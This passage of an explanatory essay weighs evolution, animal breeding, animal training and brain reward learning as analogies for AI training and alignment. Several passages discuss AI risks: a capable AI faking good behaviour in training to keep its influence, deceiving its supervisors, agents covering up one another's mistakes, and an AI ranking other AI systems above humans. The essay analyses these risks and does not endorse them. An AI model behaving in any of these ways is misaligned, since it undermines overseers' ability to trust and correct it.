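Pope compares this to a car company run by insane space clowns who fit landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but the only lesson for other manufacturers is to avoid landmines.

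*A lens on the sharp left turn* describes this as a difference in slack. Evolution discarded what billions of lives had learned, so there was an enormous amount to gain from keeping it, whereas a single AI training run resembles one continuous lifetime. Developers also lose earlier learning when they start each new model from scratch, but Pope notes that each leading model uses a multiple of the computation of the last. If each uses four times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used a third as much as the newest (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). Recovering all of that lost work would be useful, but the gain would be far smaller than a 100,000-fold jump.

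Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts Pope's account of this history. Pope's claim that animals pass information between generations only through genes is too strong, since young songbirds learn songs from adults and young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers. Kulveit also finds it suspicious that our ancestors would have gone so long without passing on knowledge if they were already able to and the benefit was so large. Perhaps they had always passed on as much knowledge as was worth the effort, until some other change made doing so much more valuable. Culture would then have been part of the leap but not its whole cause. Judging whether AI development could repeat the leap would require knowing what the other change was, which nobody has established.

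A reader of Pope's essay noted that human abilities seem to have jumped at least twice, first when people began to behave like modern humans and again much later, when enough of them lived together. Pope's explanation fits the first jump better. Culture had existed for a very long time before the second, so its arrival can't explain that one. The explanation may still extend to it, because larger populations have more people to make discoveries and lose fewer of the discoveries they make.

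Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, disputed Pope's inference rather than his account of the history. He wrote it after Pope's essay had won first prize in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He argued that rejecting every precedent whose known mechanism is absent from AI would mean rejecting most precedents. He also took Pope's example of the clowns more seriously than Pope did, because if the makers of the world's best cars turned out to be using landmines as hubcaps, that would be worth knowing before trusting any organization to avoid obvious dangers.

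In the discussion under Mowshowitz's response, Pope restated his view in terms of probability. He argued that Soares's use of evolution assumes that some general feature of optimization causes leaps like the human one, and that the leap would probably not have happened without that feature. Pope thinks the leap was almost certain with or without it, because culture was enough to cause the leap. If so, the leap is not evidence for the feature.

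Suppose the general feature would have made the human leap certain, and someone starts out 20% confident that the feature exists. If the leap had only a 5% chance without the feature, learning of the leap should raise that confidence to 83%. If culture alone made the leap 90% likely, confidence should rise only to 22%. Kulveit's doubts matter here because the less sure anyone is that culture explains the leap, the more the leap counts as evidence for the general feature.

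Mowshowitz also argued that the actual history must be a reason to worry more about AI, because everyone would surely worry less if civilization had taken millions of years to develop and humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness. Pope answered that, as he understands learning, such a world was close to impossible. Mowshowitz is right about the direction, because if observing something would lower a probability, not observing it must raise it. But the two changes can be very different in size. If the opposite history had only a 2% chance of happening and would have cut the 20% to zero, the actual history should raise the 20% to only 20.4%.

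Pope describes two ways AI could progress rapidly without any precedent in biology: AI systems could speed up AI research, or they could seek out and refine their own training data. Mowshowitz thinks both are close to the human case, since people also work out how to teach each other and produce teaching material. Pope considers the first only slightly similar and the second moderately so. He thinks the second is riskier, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture.

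Pope believed that safety methods would keep working through such progress. In support, he listed eight of these methods and eleven recent improvements in AI ability, and said he expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairings of a method with an improvement. His judgement concerned the methods of 2023, and he urged researchers to test it. One critic answered that even a small, gradual improvement would be dangerous if it produced an AI able to reflect on its own training and deceive its supervisors. The compatibility of the techniques on Pope's list would not settle whether such an AI would be dangerous, because they had not been applied to one.

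### Evolution as the whole field of AI research

Defenders of the comparison can accept Pope's argument about levels and liken evolution to the entire field of AI research, in which people try out architectures, reward functions and data, keep what works and drop the rest. A single training run then corresponds to a human lifetime.

| In biology | If selection corresponds to gradient descent | If selection corresponds to AI research |
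|---|---|---|
| Genome | Weights | Training code and reward function |
| Learning during one life | Whatever a trained model works out while in use | One training run |
| Connections in an adult brain | No lasting counterpart | Weights |
| Fitness | Training objective | What developers are trying to build |

What people want differs from both what would bring their brains the most reward and what would maximize their fitness. Under the second mapping, an AI's learned goal could likewise differ from both what scores best in training and what the developers intended.

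In an online discussion, one participant doubted that the second gap would be as wide for AI as it is for people, because developers specify what they want in much more detail than selection did. Another replied that fitness is roughly the number of grandchildren, which takes about fifty years to count, while a large training run takes about five months, a ratio of 120. They added that even this difference might disappear because an AI reads and thinks so much faster than a person. The first participant then pointed out that selection usually needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable trait, which makes the ratio at least a hundred times larger.

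How changes are made seems a better comparison than how long each process takes. When a model turns out badly, its developers can form a theory of why and change the reward accordingly, whereas natural selection involves no understanding of what genes do. Pope makes a similar objection in his reply to Mowshowitz, arguing that programmers choose a training method for reasons that had no influence on evolution, so it is hard to learn about their choices from what evolution produced. People who choose environments and rewards with a result in mind have more in common with breeders and trainers than with natural selection.

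The second mapping matches the levels correctly, because it compares learning with learning and code with genes. But it also makes a training run correspond to a lifetime, so anyone who wants to know what goals the run will produce has more reason to study how people acquire their goals than to study natural selection.

### A designer called Ev

Steven Byrnes, who studies what neuroscience implies for AI safety, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor match for AI training. He thinks the human example still contains a warning, which he illustrates with a story that replaces natural selection with a designer. A demigod called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She is intelligent but can't foresee everything.

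Ev first gives the humans a powerful learning algorithm so they can learn how the world works. Then she writes a reward function. She doesn't want them to get injured, so she adds pain. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts a detector on the tongue and makes sweetness rewarding, more so when they are hungry. She adds other drives, each for a sensible reason. She runs groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped, and leaves. In 2025 she comes back to see how they are doing.

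Much of human behavior would be surprising to someone who knew only that evolution selected humans for reproduction. People care about the position of Jupiter and about exactly which tattoos they have. They take drugs to suppress the hunger they evolved to feel, and hormones to prevent pregnancy. Humans evolved to enjoy looking out from high places because it helped them notice food and danger, but some now satisfy that taste by climbing imaginary mountains in a video game.

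Byrnes sees these changes as a drift toward wireheading, which means stimulating a reward system directly instead of doing what it was meant to reward. Ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl all act on inborn drives more directly than the things they replaced. He doesn't claim that individuals want to wirehead. Most people who have never taken cocaine don't want to start, even though it would be rewarding. The drift happens over generations, as people invent things and keep the ones they like.

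Byrnes declines to say whether Ev would be pleased or angry. She might have wanted copies of DNA or descendants of any kind, and either wish could have led her to the same design. He claims only that she would be surprised, and that programmers who write rewards for an AI might be surprised in the same way.

The story defends part of the evolutionary argument against Pope's objection. Ev is a programmer who writes a reward function, as AI developers do, and the learning that follows corresponds to training. She also has intentions, so we can ask whether the results match them. She can choose each reward for a good reason and confirm in testing that the behaviour looks right, yet fail to foresee what her creatures will do after they have transformed their surroundings. The creatures still like some of what she rewarded, such as sweet food and one another's company, and Byrnes doesn't need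 to claim otherwise.

It is still the same human history, so it isn't a second case. Ev also had a handicap that AI developers don't share, because her humans, like our real ancestors, had no concept of genetic fitness that she could teach them to value. A language model has been trained on text about kindness, honesty and helpfulness in millions of contexts before anyone trains it to be helpful. One reader of Byrnes's essay added that court judgments, moral philosophy and written specifications give a model a far more detailed account of what people want than humans ever got about fitness from hunger and pain. Byrnes replied that he worried about whether a motive to be helpful would survive repeated changes in how the AI understood the world, and that a detailed description doesn't settle this.

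The most important difference is that Ev went away, whereas developers can test a system, watch it at work and correct it. Byrnes calls supervision during use a big deal. He is less hopeful about testing beforehand, because no test can cover ideas that an AI hasn't had yet. He says he has watched people all his life and can look into his own mind, but he still can't predict what humanity will be like in the far future.

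Byrnes's warning therefore applies mainly to AI systems that learn and act for long periods without close supervision. Such a system would have to produce new ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on them. Human mathematicians did all three for centuries without any machine to check their proofs. In early 2025, Byrnes said that publicly available models could not yet do this to any significant degree, mainly because they couldn't build on what they had worked out in earlier conversations. But he expected developers to eventually build systems that could, since nobody can hand a company over to an AI that can't learn new things.

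### Learning while the model runs

Language models do learn something while in use. If a prompt contains a few sentences translated into an invented language, a model can often translate another one, although its weights have not changed. This is called in-context learning, and its results exist only in the model's temporary activations. Reasoning models also write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, in which they try an approach, detect a mistake and start again.

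Language models look much like a case of two-level optimisation. Gradient descent slowly shapes the weights, and the weights make faster learning possible within a conversation, though the model loses most of what it learned when the conversation ends. One commentator has suggested that very long chains of reasoning come close to meeting Pope's three conditions for a leap like the human one.

Evolution and neural network training still differ in two large ways. When a chain of reasoning ends in a correct answer, typical reinforcement learning makes both the steps and the answer more probable, whereas natural selection can't reinforce the particular thoughts a person has during their life. The model also begins each chain with everything it learned in training, including what it knows about human wishes, while a baby begins with none of its parents' knowledge.

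The amount of inner learning differs too. Even if each token counts as one step of inner learning, a model that writes 50,000 tokens before it receives a score takes about 25,000 times fewer steps than the 1.26 billion updates Pope counts in a human generation. The comparison is crude because a token and a brain update are not the same thing, and longer tasks would narrow the difference.

AI training would be more like the human case if the inner learning lasted. An agent could work for weeks, keep notes on what it had found, and leave them for other agents to read. Developers could then train later models on the results, and the notes would partly fill the role that culture filled for humans. During the weeks between training updates, the agents could also change their working aims in the notes. Gradient descent would not correct the change, but a person who read the notes might. Ev could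 not correct such changes in humans because she was away for the whole 100,000 years.

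## Breeding, training and caring for animals

Unlike evolution, breeders and trainers keep working with their animals and change their methods when the results aren't what they want. AI developers do the same with their models, so bred and trained animals may be better evidence than human evolution about what AI training will produce.

People also use animals in a different argument about AI. In breeding and training, humans stand for the developer and the animal stands for the AI. But when someone asks how humans treat gorillas or chickens, the animals stand for us and humans stand for a powerful AI. A pet dog could therefore be used as evidence both that people can breed an animal to be friendly and that a powerful species can be fond of a weaker one.

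### Breeding on purpose

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training, mainly because people can shape training deliberately. He thought animal breeding would be a better analogy and would support a much more tentative conclusion.

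He imagined a programme that bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, or willingness to let others correct them. He thought these people would quite likely stay friendly and corrigible across everything that humans now do. If the smartest of them kept running the programme carefully, he found it plausible that it would fail only once abilities were very far beyond those of present humans.

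This is Christiano's judgement about an experiment that nobody has done, and he says that he states most of his disagreements without argument. He also expects the friendliness to fail at some level, and how far off that level is depends on whether the breeders keep up with what they breed. For AI, keeping up would mean testing and correcting each generation of models before building a slightly more capable one, perhaps with help from models that people already trust. Christiano expects abilities to rise gradually enough for this. If Soares is right about a sharp left turn, one generation could be far more capable than the people and models supervising it.

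The same essay gives a reason to doubt that AI training would go as smoothly as breeding. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently capable AI might score well in training for almost any motive, because scoring well would preserve its influence. A female fox can't act tame in order to have pups, because she doesn't know why a farmer lets her breed. Christiano's imagined humans could pretend in this way, so their breeders would need some way to tell which of them were friendly and which were acting friendly out of ambition.

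Other supporters of the comparison stress that breeders choose an animal's surroundings as well as its parents. People kept dogs in houses and with flocks, and chose the ones that behaved well there, much as developers choose the text and tasks that a model learns from. Breeders can also favour traits that would never have helped in the wild, such as very small size. A child's brain is more constrained, because its reward circuitry is largely fixed at birth. A comment on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* concludes optimistically that developers could select AI systems to be much more helpful and self-sacrificing than any human.

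Dogs turned out fairly close to what breeders wanted. Most breeds rarely attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. But one supporter of the comparison worries about what a dog would do if it became superintelligent. Dogs love the people who feed them, stroke them and throw balls for them. A dog that could remake the world might create beings who did all this better than humans and never left for work or got tired. It might then neglect the original humans, alter them against their will, or kill them to make room.

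Breeders have never had to distinguish a dog that loves people from a dog that loves what people do for it, because the two have always behaved alike. Similarly, the doors in the maze were always red, so an agent that sought doors behaved like one that sought red things. The supporter who raised this worry answers that anyone breeding dogs up to superintelligence would have a long time to select for better values. That may be true, but someone would have to think of the difference and create situations where the two kinds of dog behave differently.

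Breeders also have much cruder tools than AI developers. They have to wait for useful variations to appear, and each choice of parents affects thousands of genes at once, whereas gradient descent adjusts each weight separately. Training can give a network abilities that no breeder could give a dog, such as fluent English.

A member of Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, speaking unofficially, gave a different reason to distrust the comparison. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection hid them from deer but left them conspicuous to humans. Developers likewise select for good behaviour in the respects they test, while everything else about the system can vary freely. Even dog breeders, who start from a familiar animal, got bulldogs and pugs that struggle to breathe. Developers training a neural network have no such familiar starting point, so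 the unexpected results could be much stranger.

One critic replied that training does not pick at random from all the networks that would pass the tests, because theory and experiments suggest that it favours those that compute relatively simple functions. If so, most of the bizarre possibilities are unlikely, and the danger is that the simplest function that fits the training data is not the one the developers intended. For example, an agent that has only seen red doors may learn to seek red because red is simpler than "door". The choice of training data therefore matters more than the number of ways a system could go wrong.

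### The Siberian foxes

The best-known attempt to breed an animal for friendliness began in Siberia in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to know whether selecting for tameness alone would also produce the floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats found in many domestic animals. He started with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Trut, who took over the experiment after Belyaev's death, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

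The researchers did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any tameness would come from their genes. Once a month, from when a pup was one month old until it was six or seven months old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the team graded each fox for tameness. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class tolerated handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. In the years before Trut's report, the team typically let no more than 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed.

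By the sixth generation, some pups were so eager for human contact that the team added a class above the others, which they called the domesticated elite. These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. They made up 2% of the sixth generation, according to Trut's later Scientific American article, *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Their share rose to 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70 to 80% by 1999. Trut and her colleagues also swapped newborns between mothers and transplanted embryos between tame and aggressive vixens. From this work they estimated that genes explained about 35% of the differences in how foxes reacted to an experimenter.

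A standard formula gives a rough idea of how fast such a programme can work:

R = h² × S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes, and R is how far their offspring exceed the same average. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males are on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the tamest 20% of females are 1.40 above it, so the average parent is 1.73 above. With h² at 0.35, the offspring gain about 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or about six standard deviations over ten generations. Only about one animal in a billion in the starting population would be that tame. Real programmes slow down as they use up the available variation, but breeders can still get animals far beyond any they started with by combining genes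 that were already there.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, challenged the popular story that Belyaev turned wild animals into pets in ten generations. They traced his founding foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes in captivity since the late nineteenth century. A fur-trade promoter sent 65 pairs from there to Russia in 1928, and a photograph from 1922 shows him holding one of his foxes in his arms. The population was therefore already friendly to people to some degree. When Belyaev tried the same thing with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and he gave up.

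Lord and colleagues also examined the physical changes. They found that most of the traits had appeared in Canada before the experiment, and that nobody had shown the tamest individual foxes to be the likeliest to have them. These are the frequencies they collected:

| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes | Already known in Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
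| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears that stay floppy for longer | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

In a population this small, even the large differences could be due to chance. Trut disputed part of the critique. She accepted that some fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive but put them at less than 10%, according to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepted some points about the foxes' origins but considered the tests for physical traits too strict. The change in behaviour is not in dispute. Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes differ in heritable ways. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a study of the foxes' genes, also attributes the rapid early progress to variation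 the founders already had.

The critique weakens two lessons that people might draw for AI. The foxes are poor evidence that selecting for one trait unexpectedly changes others, because white patches and floppy ears may have had little to do with tameness. They are also poor evidence that a breeder can quickly make any creature friendly, since the attempt with otters, which had a different starting point, failed. If anything, the result suggests that AI developers should care about what a model is like before they start rewarding it. A base model's training text includes both kind and cruel characters, and later training may mostly make some of these patterns more common, in which case pre-training would matter in the way that Belyaev's founding foxes did.

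The team selected foxes for how they reacted to a person's hand, and the foxes acquired a trait close to that. Their eagerness for human attention did not make them gentle in general. In group tests, pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's favour. Several tame foxes escaped from the farm over the years and all eventually came back, but Trut thought they probably couldn't have survived in the wild. They could have returned out of attachment or hunger, because no fox was ever able to live without people. The same uncertainty applies to an AI that stays cooperative while it depends on its developers.

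### Hens that share a cage

A breeder who measures one animal at a time can miss what it does to the others. Suppose ten hens share a cage and each lays 200 eggs a year. A bully lays 20 more because she drives the others from the food, but she costs each of her nine cagemates 10 eggs:

| Cage | Eggs from each bully | Eggs from each peaceful hen | Eggs from the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullies | none | 200 | 2,000 |
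| One bully | 220 | 190 | 1,930 |
| Ten bullies | 130 | none | 1,300 |

If a farmer keeps bullies and peaceful hens in the same cage and breeds from the hen that lays the most eggs, he selects a bully. After enough generations, his cages are full of bullies, and every hen lays fewer eggs than the birds he started with. If he instead breeds from the cages that produce the most eggs in total, he selects peaceful hens.

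Starting in 1982, Muir tried the second method on White Leghorn hens (*Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*, 1996). He caged the daughters of each cockerel together and kept or rejected the whole family. The aim, according to a companion paper (Craig and Muir, 1996), was to improve survival and egg production in the group. In shared cages, 68% of second-generation hens died within a year, compared with 8.8% of the sixth generation. The selected hens also laid better and lost fewer feathers (Hester, Muir and colleagues, 1996).

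Muir compared his selected hens with an unselected control line, whose members lived one to a cage. His results show that choosing whole families greatly reduced deaths. They don't show how many more hens would have died if he had chosen the best individual layers, although the arithmetic gives a reason to expect a worse result. The experiment is nevertheless often retold as a comparison of two ways of breeding. The lecture slides *Genetic improvement of socially affected traits*, for instance, include a line of hens selected on each hen's own egg count.

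Caging sisters together mattered for the same reason that relatedness matters in Hamilton's rule. Sisters share many genes, so a family with genes for bullying suffers from its own pecking, and the breeder rejects it. If the breeder had mixed unrelated hens, a bully's victims would mostly have carried other genes, and the cage's total would have been a weaker guide to the bully's genes.

The lesson applies fairly directly to AI agents that share a computer, a budget or a set of files. If developers reward each agent for its own finished tasks, they may favour agents that take resources from the rest. Rewarding the joint result removes that incentive but makes it harder to tell which agent helped. It also doesn't make the agents loyal to the developers. Muir's hens became less dangerous to one another, but nobody selected them for how they treated the farmer. Similarly, a team of AI agents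 could learn to cover up one another's mistakes if their shared score depended on looking competent.

### Trained animals that went back to instinct

Unlike a breeder, a trainer can't change the traits an animal is born with. Keller and Marian Breland had studied under B. F. Skinner, the psychologist best known for showing how rewards shape behaviour, and ran a business that trained animals for shows and advertisements. Their paper *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reported cases in which training with rewards seemed to succeed but later stopped working.

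The Brelands taught a raccoon to pick up coins and drop them into a container in exchange for food. The raccoon could manage one coin, but with two it began rubbing them together and became less and less willing to let go. Raccoons handle food in much the same way. JoVE's *Instinctive Drift*, an educational video article, explains that the coins had become a substitute for food because they were so closely associated with it. Pigs that learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank eventually began dropping them, pushing them with their snouts and tossing them in the air, as pigs do when they root for food. When the Brelands made the pigs hungrier, the problem got worse.

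This behaviour delayed the animals' food or lost them the food entirely, so it was not reward hacking. The Brelands called the pattern instinctive drift. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought it looked more like Pavlov's kind of learning than Skinner's. Pavlov's dogs drooled at a signal because food followed it, whether or not drooling earned them anything. Similarly, an object that reliably comes before food can make an animal treat it like food, even if doing so delays the meal.

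In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland Bailey recalls that some of Skinner's followers, and at first Skinner himself, thought the Brelands were abandoning their field. The Brelands continued to train animals with rewards, but chose tasks that suited the species. When more than half of the chickens they were teaching to stand on a platform began to scratch at it, the Brelands turned the scratching into a "dancing chicken" act.

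A language model also has strong tendencies before anyone rewards it, because pre-training has already made some responses far more likely than others. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model strengthens their hold. For two possible responses, the ideal end point of such training is

odds after = odds before × e^(Δr/β)

where Δr is the difference between their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the rewarded response had one chance in a thousand at the start, the alternative had the other 999, and the reward difference is 1. With β at 0.1 the rewarded response ends up with a probability of about 96%. With β at 0.2 it reaches only 13%. The same reward can therefore produce a nearly complete change or hardly any, depending on how strongly training holds the model to its old habits.

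This formula does not predict that the raccoon would lose a skill it had already learned, even though the Brelands were still rewarding it. The formula describes a balance between reward and habit, and training that reaches this balance should stay there. Gradient descent has no known counterpart to the separate, food-related system that seems to have interfered with the raccoon's training. If a model takes longer and longer to do a task and scores worse as a result, further training should push it the other way. An AI case of instinctive drift would need to show both the return of an old pattern from pre-training and a fall in reward that continued training did not reverse.

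In AI training, as in animal training, rewards can only strengthen something the learner already does. A dog trainer who wants a somersault can't wait for one to happen by accident, so he rewards a lowered head, then a tucked chin, and so on. Likewise, if a model gives a certain answer once in a million attempts, 10,000 attempts have only about a 1% chance of producing it. Developers therefore show the model examples first, or begin with easier tasks. When a goal is very unlike anything the model has picked up from text, they should expect to need more of this preparation, and they have less reason to assume that success on the early steps means the model has learned the full goal.

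### What humans do with power over animals

The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts humans in the animals' position in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now survive only as far as humans allow. Most people bear gorillas no ill will, but gorillas have no say in whether someone clears their forest. Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans could keep control of their own future alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

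The treatment of farm animals suggests that being useful to a more powerful species may be worse than being in its way. Humans slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and raise a large share of them in crowded sheds. Few people who buy the meat wish the animals harm, but they want cheap food and rarely think about where it came from. Farming has also made chickens far more numerous than they would otherwise be, so a species can be very successful at spreading its genes while its members live badly.

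These examples support the claim that intelligence does not by itself bring concern for the weak. They are much weaker evidence on whether training can instil such concern, because nobody shaped humans to look after gorillas or chickens. Selection favoured people who ate animals, and no breeder rejected those who were cruel to them. A comparable AI would be one whose developers rewarded it only for getting things done, regardless of how it treated people.

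Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks alignment researchers should study how people come to have their values. He and others who share his approach see more hope in the exceptions, the people who come to value animals for their own sake. Some give up meat, nurse injured birds, or spend their savings on an old dog's operation. Their brains must have acquired that concern somehow, and whoever understood how might be able to produce it in an AI. One of these researchers pointed out that the principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes, even though no bird can lift a ton.

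Critics doubt that whatever makes people kind would survive a large difference in power. People may treat one another well because they are roughly equal in strength and need each other's cooperation. Someone who had been able to destroy all opposition since childhood would probably be less considerate. Even concern for the weak can be insurance, because healthy people may fall ill and so have a reason to support rules that protect the sick. An AI that never expected to be weak would not have that reason.

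Parents are a counterexample, since they have almost complete power over a small child and most of them use it for the child's benefit. But natural selection strongly favored parents who cared about their own children, and there was no similar selection for caring about dogs. Concern for pets is probably parental care that extends to animals that resemble babies closely enough, and some vegans say they see animals much as they see children. Extending care this way doesn't help people spread their genes, but it does benefit the animals.

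A value that spreads in this way is good for a weaker party that wants to be treated well, but it isn't very dependable. People are more protective of puppies than of piglets. Owners who adore their pugs keep buying the breed because they like its flat face, even though the dogs struggle to breathe. Similarly, an AI could sincerely care about humans, but its care could depend on which human traits it likes.

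Optimists also argue that if some people care about animals far more than others do, ordinary variation in genes and upbringing must be able to change this concern a great deal. Picking the most caring person out of a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no choices, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and AI developers can apply far more selection than that. But they would have to select for real concern rather than the appearance of it, and even the most caring person in a thousand has never held the kind of power that people fear an AI might have.

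Upbringing also seems to affect how much people value animals relative to humans. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) ran two studies with 622 participants, asking adults and children aged five to nine to choose between saving different numbers of humans and different numbers of dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs or pigs. Children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued one dog's life as much as one person's. They cared less about pigs, but most still chose ten pigs over one human.

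The authors conclude that people probably learn from those around them that humans matter far more than animals. The study doesn't show that concern for animals is inborn, because five-year-olds have already heard many stories in which animals talk and wear clothes. It also measured what participants said about imaginary emergencies, which may not match how they act. Many children who said they would save ten pigs also eat ham. The study does suggest that culture can greatly change whom people care about within a few years, in this case by reducing their concern for animals.

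A language model learns mostly from text by people who have already absorbed the adult view that humans matter most. But humans wrote almost all the text in which humans matter more than other creatures, so "humans matter most" and "our own kind matters most" fit it about equally well. A model that learned the second rule and came to regard other AI systems as its own kind would rank humans below them, as the adults in the study ranked pigs below humans. Developers can separate the two rules in training by including examples in which an AI puts people ahead of other AI systems.

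## How the brain's innate reward system steers learning

The Brelands' raccoon got its food from a person, but circuits in its own brain made the food rewarding. Babies likewise don't need to be taught that milk is good or that a pinprick is bad. Writers who think the brain is a better guide to AI than evolution start from inborn reactions like these. In their view, most of what adults care about is learned, and the innate reward system steers that learning much as a reward steers the training of a neural network.

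### A part that learns and a part that steers

*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the most explicit version of this picture. It divides the brain by whether a region must learn before it is useful. The learning part includes the cortex (the folded outer sheet), the striatum (a deeper structure that helps select actions), the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Byrnes estimates that this part makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and thinks its early outputs are close to random. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It contains inborn rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, and sends the learning part signals about what is going well or badly.

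According to Byrnes, a squirrel's cortex and a human's learn in roughly similar ways, but the squirrel's brainstem may reward burying nuts, while the human's may reward high social status. He admits this is oversimplified. Elsewhere, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he counts dozens of innate drives, including pain and the wish for other people's approval.

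Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who work on brain-inspired AI, divide the brain in much the same way. So does an essay in the magazine Asterisk, whose author has worked on AI and neuroscience. The essay cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain, which found that a disproportionate number of distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if Byrnes's theory is right, because a general learner can be built from repeated parts, while a set of instincts needs many special ones. But the finding doesn't show that the cortex starts out blank, since a cortex with fewer cell types could still have a good deal of inborn structure.

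Byrnes's division of the brain into two parts resembles an older theory that neuroscientists have rejected. In the 1960s Paul MacLean proposed a "triune brain", in which evolution added a mammalian layer and then a rational one on top of a reptilian core. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek, among others, has pointed out that the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. Byrnes accepts this but says his version doesn't depend on the layers having evolved in order. He thinks both parts are at least half a billion years old, and notes that even fruit flies send smell signals to two centres, one for learning and one for inborn reactions.

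Researchers disagree about how blank the learning part of the brain is at birth. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has argued that most of an animal's abilities come from wiring that the genome specifies, and that learning during life adds comparatively little. Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, argues that infants are born with knowledge of objects, numbers and other people. If they are right, a newborn's cortex is more like a pre-trained network than a random one, and reward may shape some adult values less than Byrnes supposes. The comparison with AI can still hold if the boundary between the two parts is blurred, provided that inborn circuits supply much of the signal and experience fills in what people come to want.

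### Learning from surprise

The usual mathematical account of how reward changes a brain comes from reinforcement learning. It uses the reward prediction error, which is the difference between what an animal expected and what it got:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

- s is the situation the animal was in a moment ago, and s′ is the one it is in now.
- r is the reward that arrives between the two.
- V(s) is how much reward the animal expected from s onwards, and V(s′) is how much it expects from s′ onwards.
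- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- δ (delta) is the error. It is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse.

After each step, the animal adds a fraction α of the error δ to its old estimate, so new V(s) = old V(s) + α × δ.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice with a reward value of 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the monkey expects roughly no reward just before it. No more reward follows the juice.

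| Trial | Value of the light at the start | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives | Value of the light at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

In the second trial, the error at the light is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. As the monkey learns, the prediction error moves from the juice to the light. If the experimenter withheld the juice on a fourth trial, the error when the juice was due would be −0.875.

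Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to the difference between expected and received reward. At first the neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted juice, the burst came at the cue, and the juice produced no extra firing. When the juice failed to come, firing dropped below its normal rate at about the time it was due. Researchers had already developed the mathematics of learning from this difference for machines and for theories of animal learning, so finding the same pattern in neurons was a strong reason to think that brains and some AI systems learn from reward in similar ways.

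The formula leaves open where r comes from. Juice is a fairly simple case, because inborn circuits respond to sweetness. But a young songbird gets no food for singing well. It memorizes an older bird's song and practises thousands of times, and Asterisk describes dopamine neurons that respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorized song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal. Its reward therefore depends on the sound, the memorized song and who is listening. Brains also seem to use more than one signal. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different information to different compartments of the learning centre.

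### The rats that changed their minds about salt

In the juice example, the monkey's estimate of the light changes only after it has received the juice or failed to. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, found a case in which a learned estimate seemed to change without any new experience of the outcome.

Researchers repeatedly showed rats a metal lever that slid briefly into view, and each time the rats then tasted water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found this disgusting and learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats of sodium, a state the rats had never been in, and showed them the lever again. The rats immediately jumped on it and gnawed it, even though intense saltiness had always been unpleasant to them.

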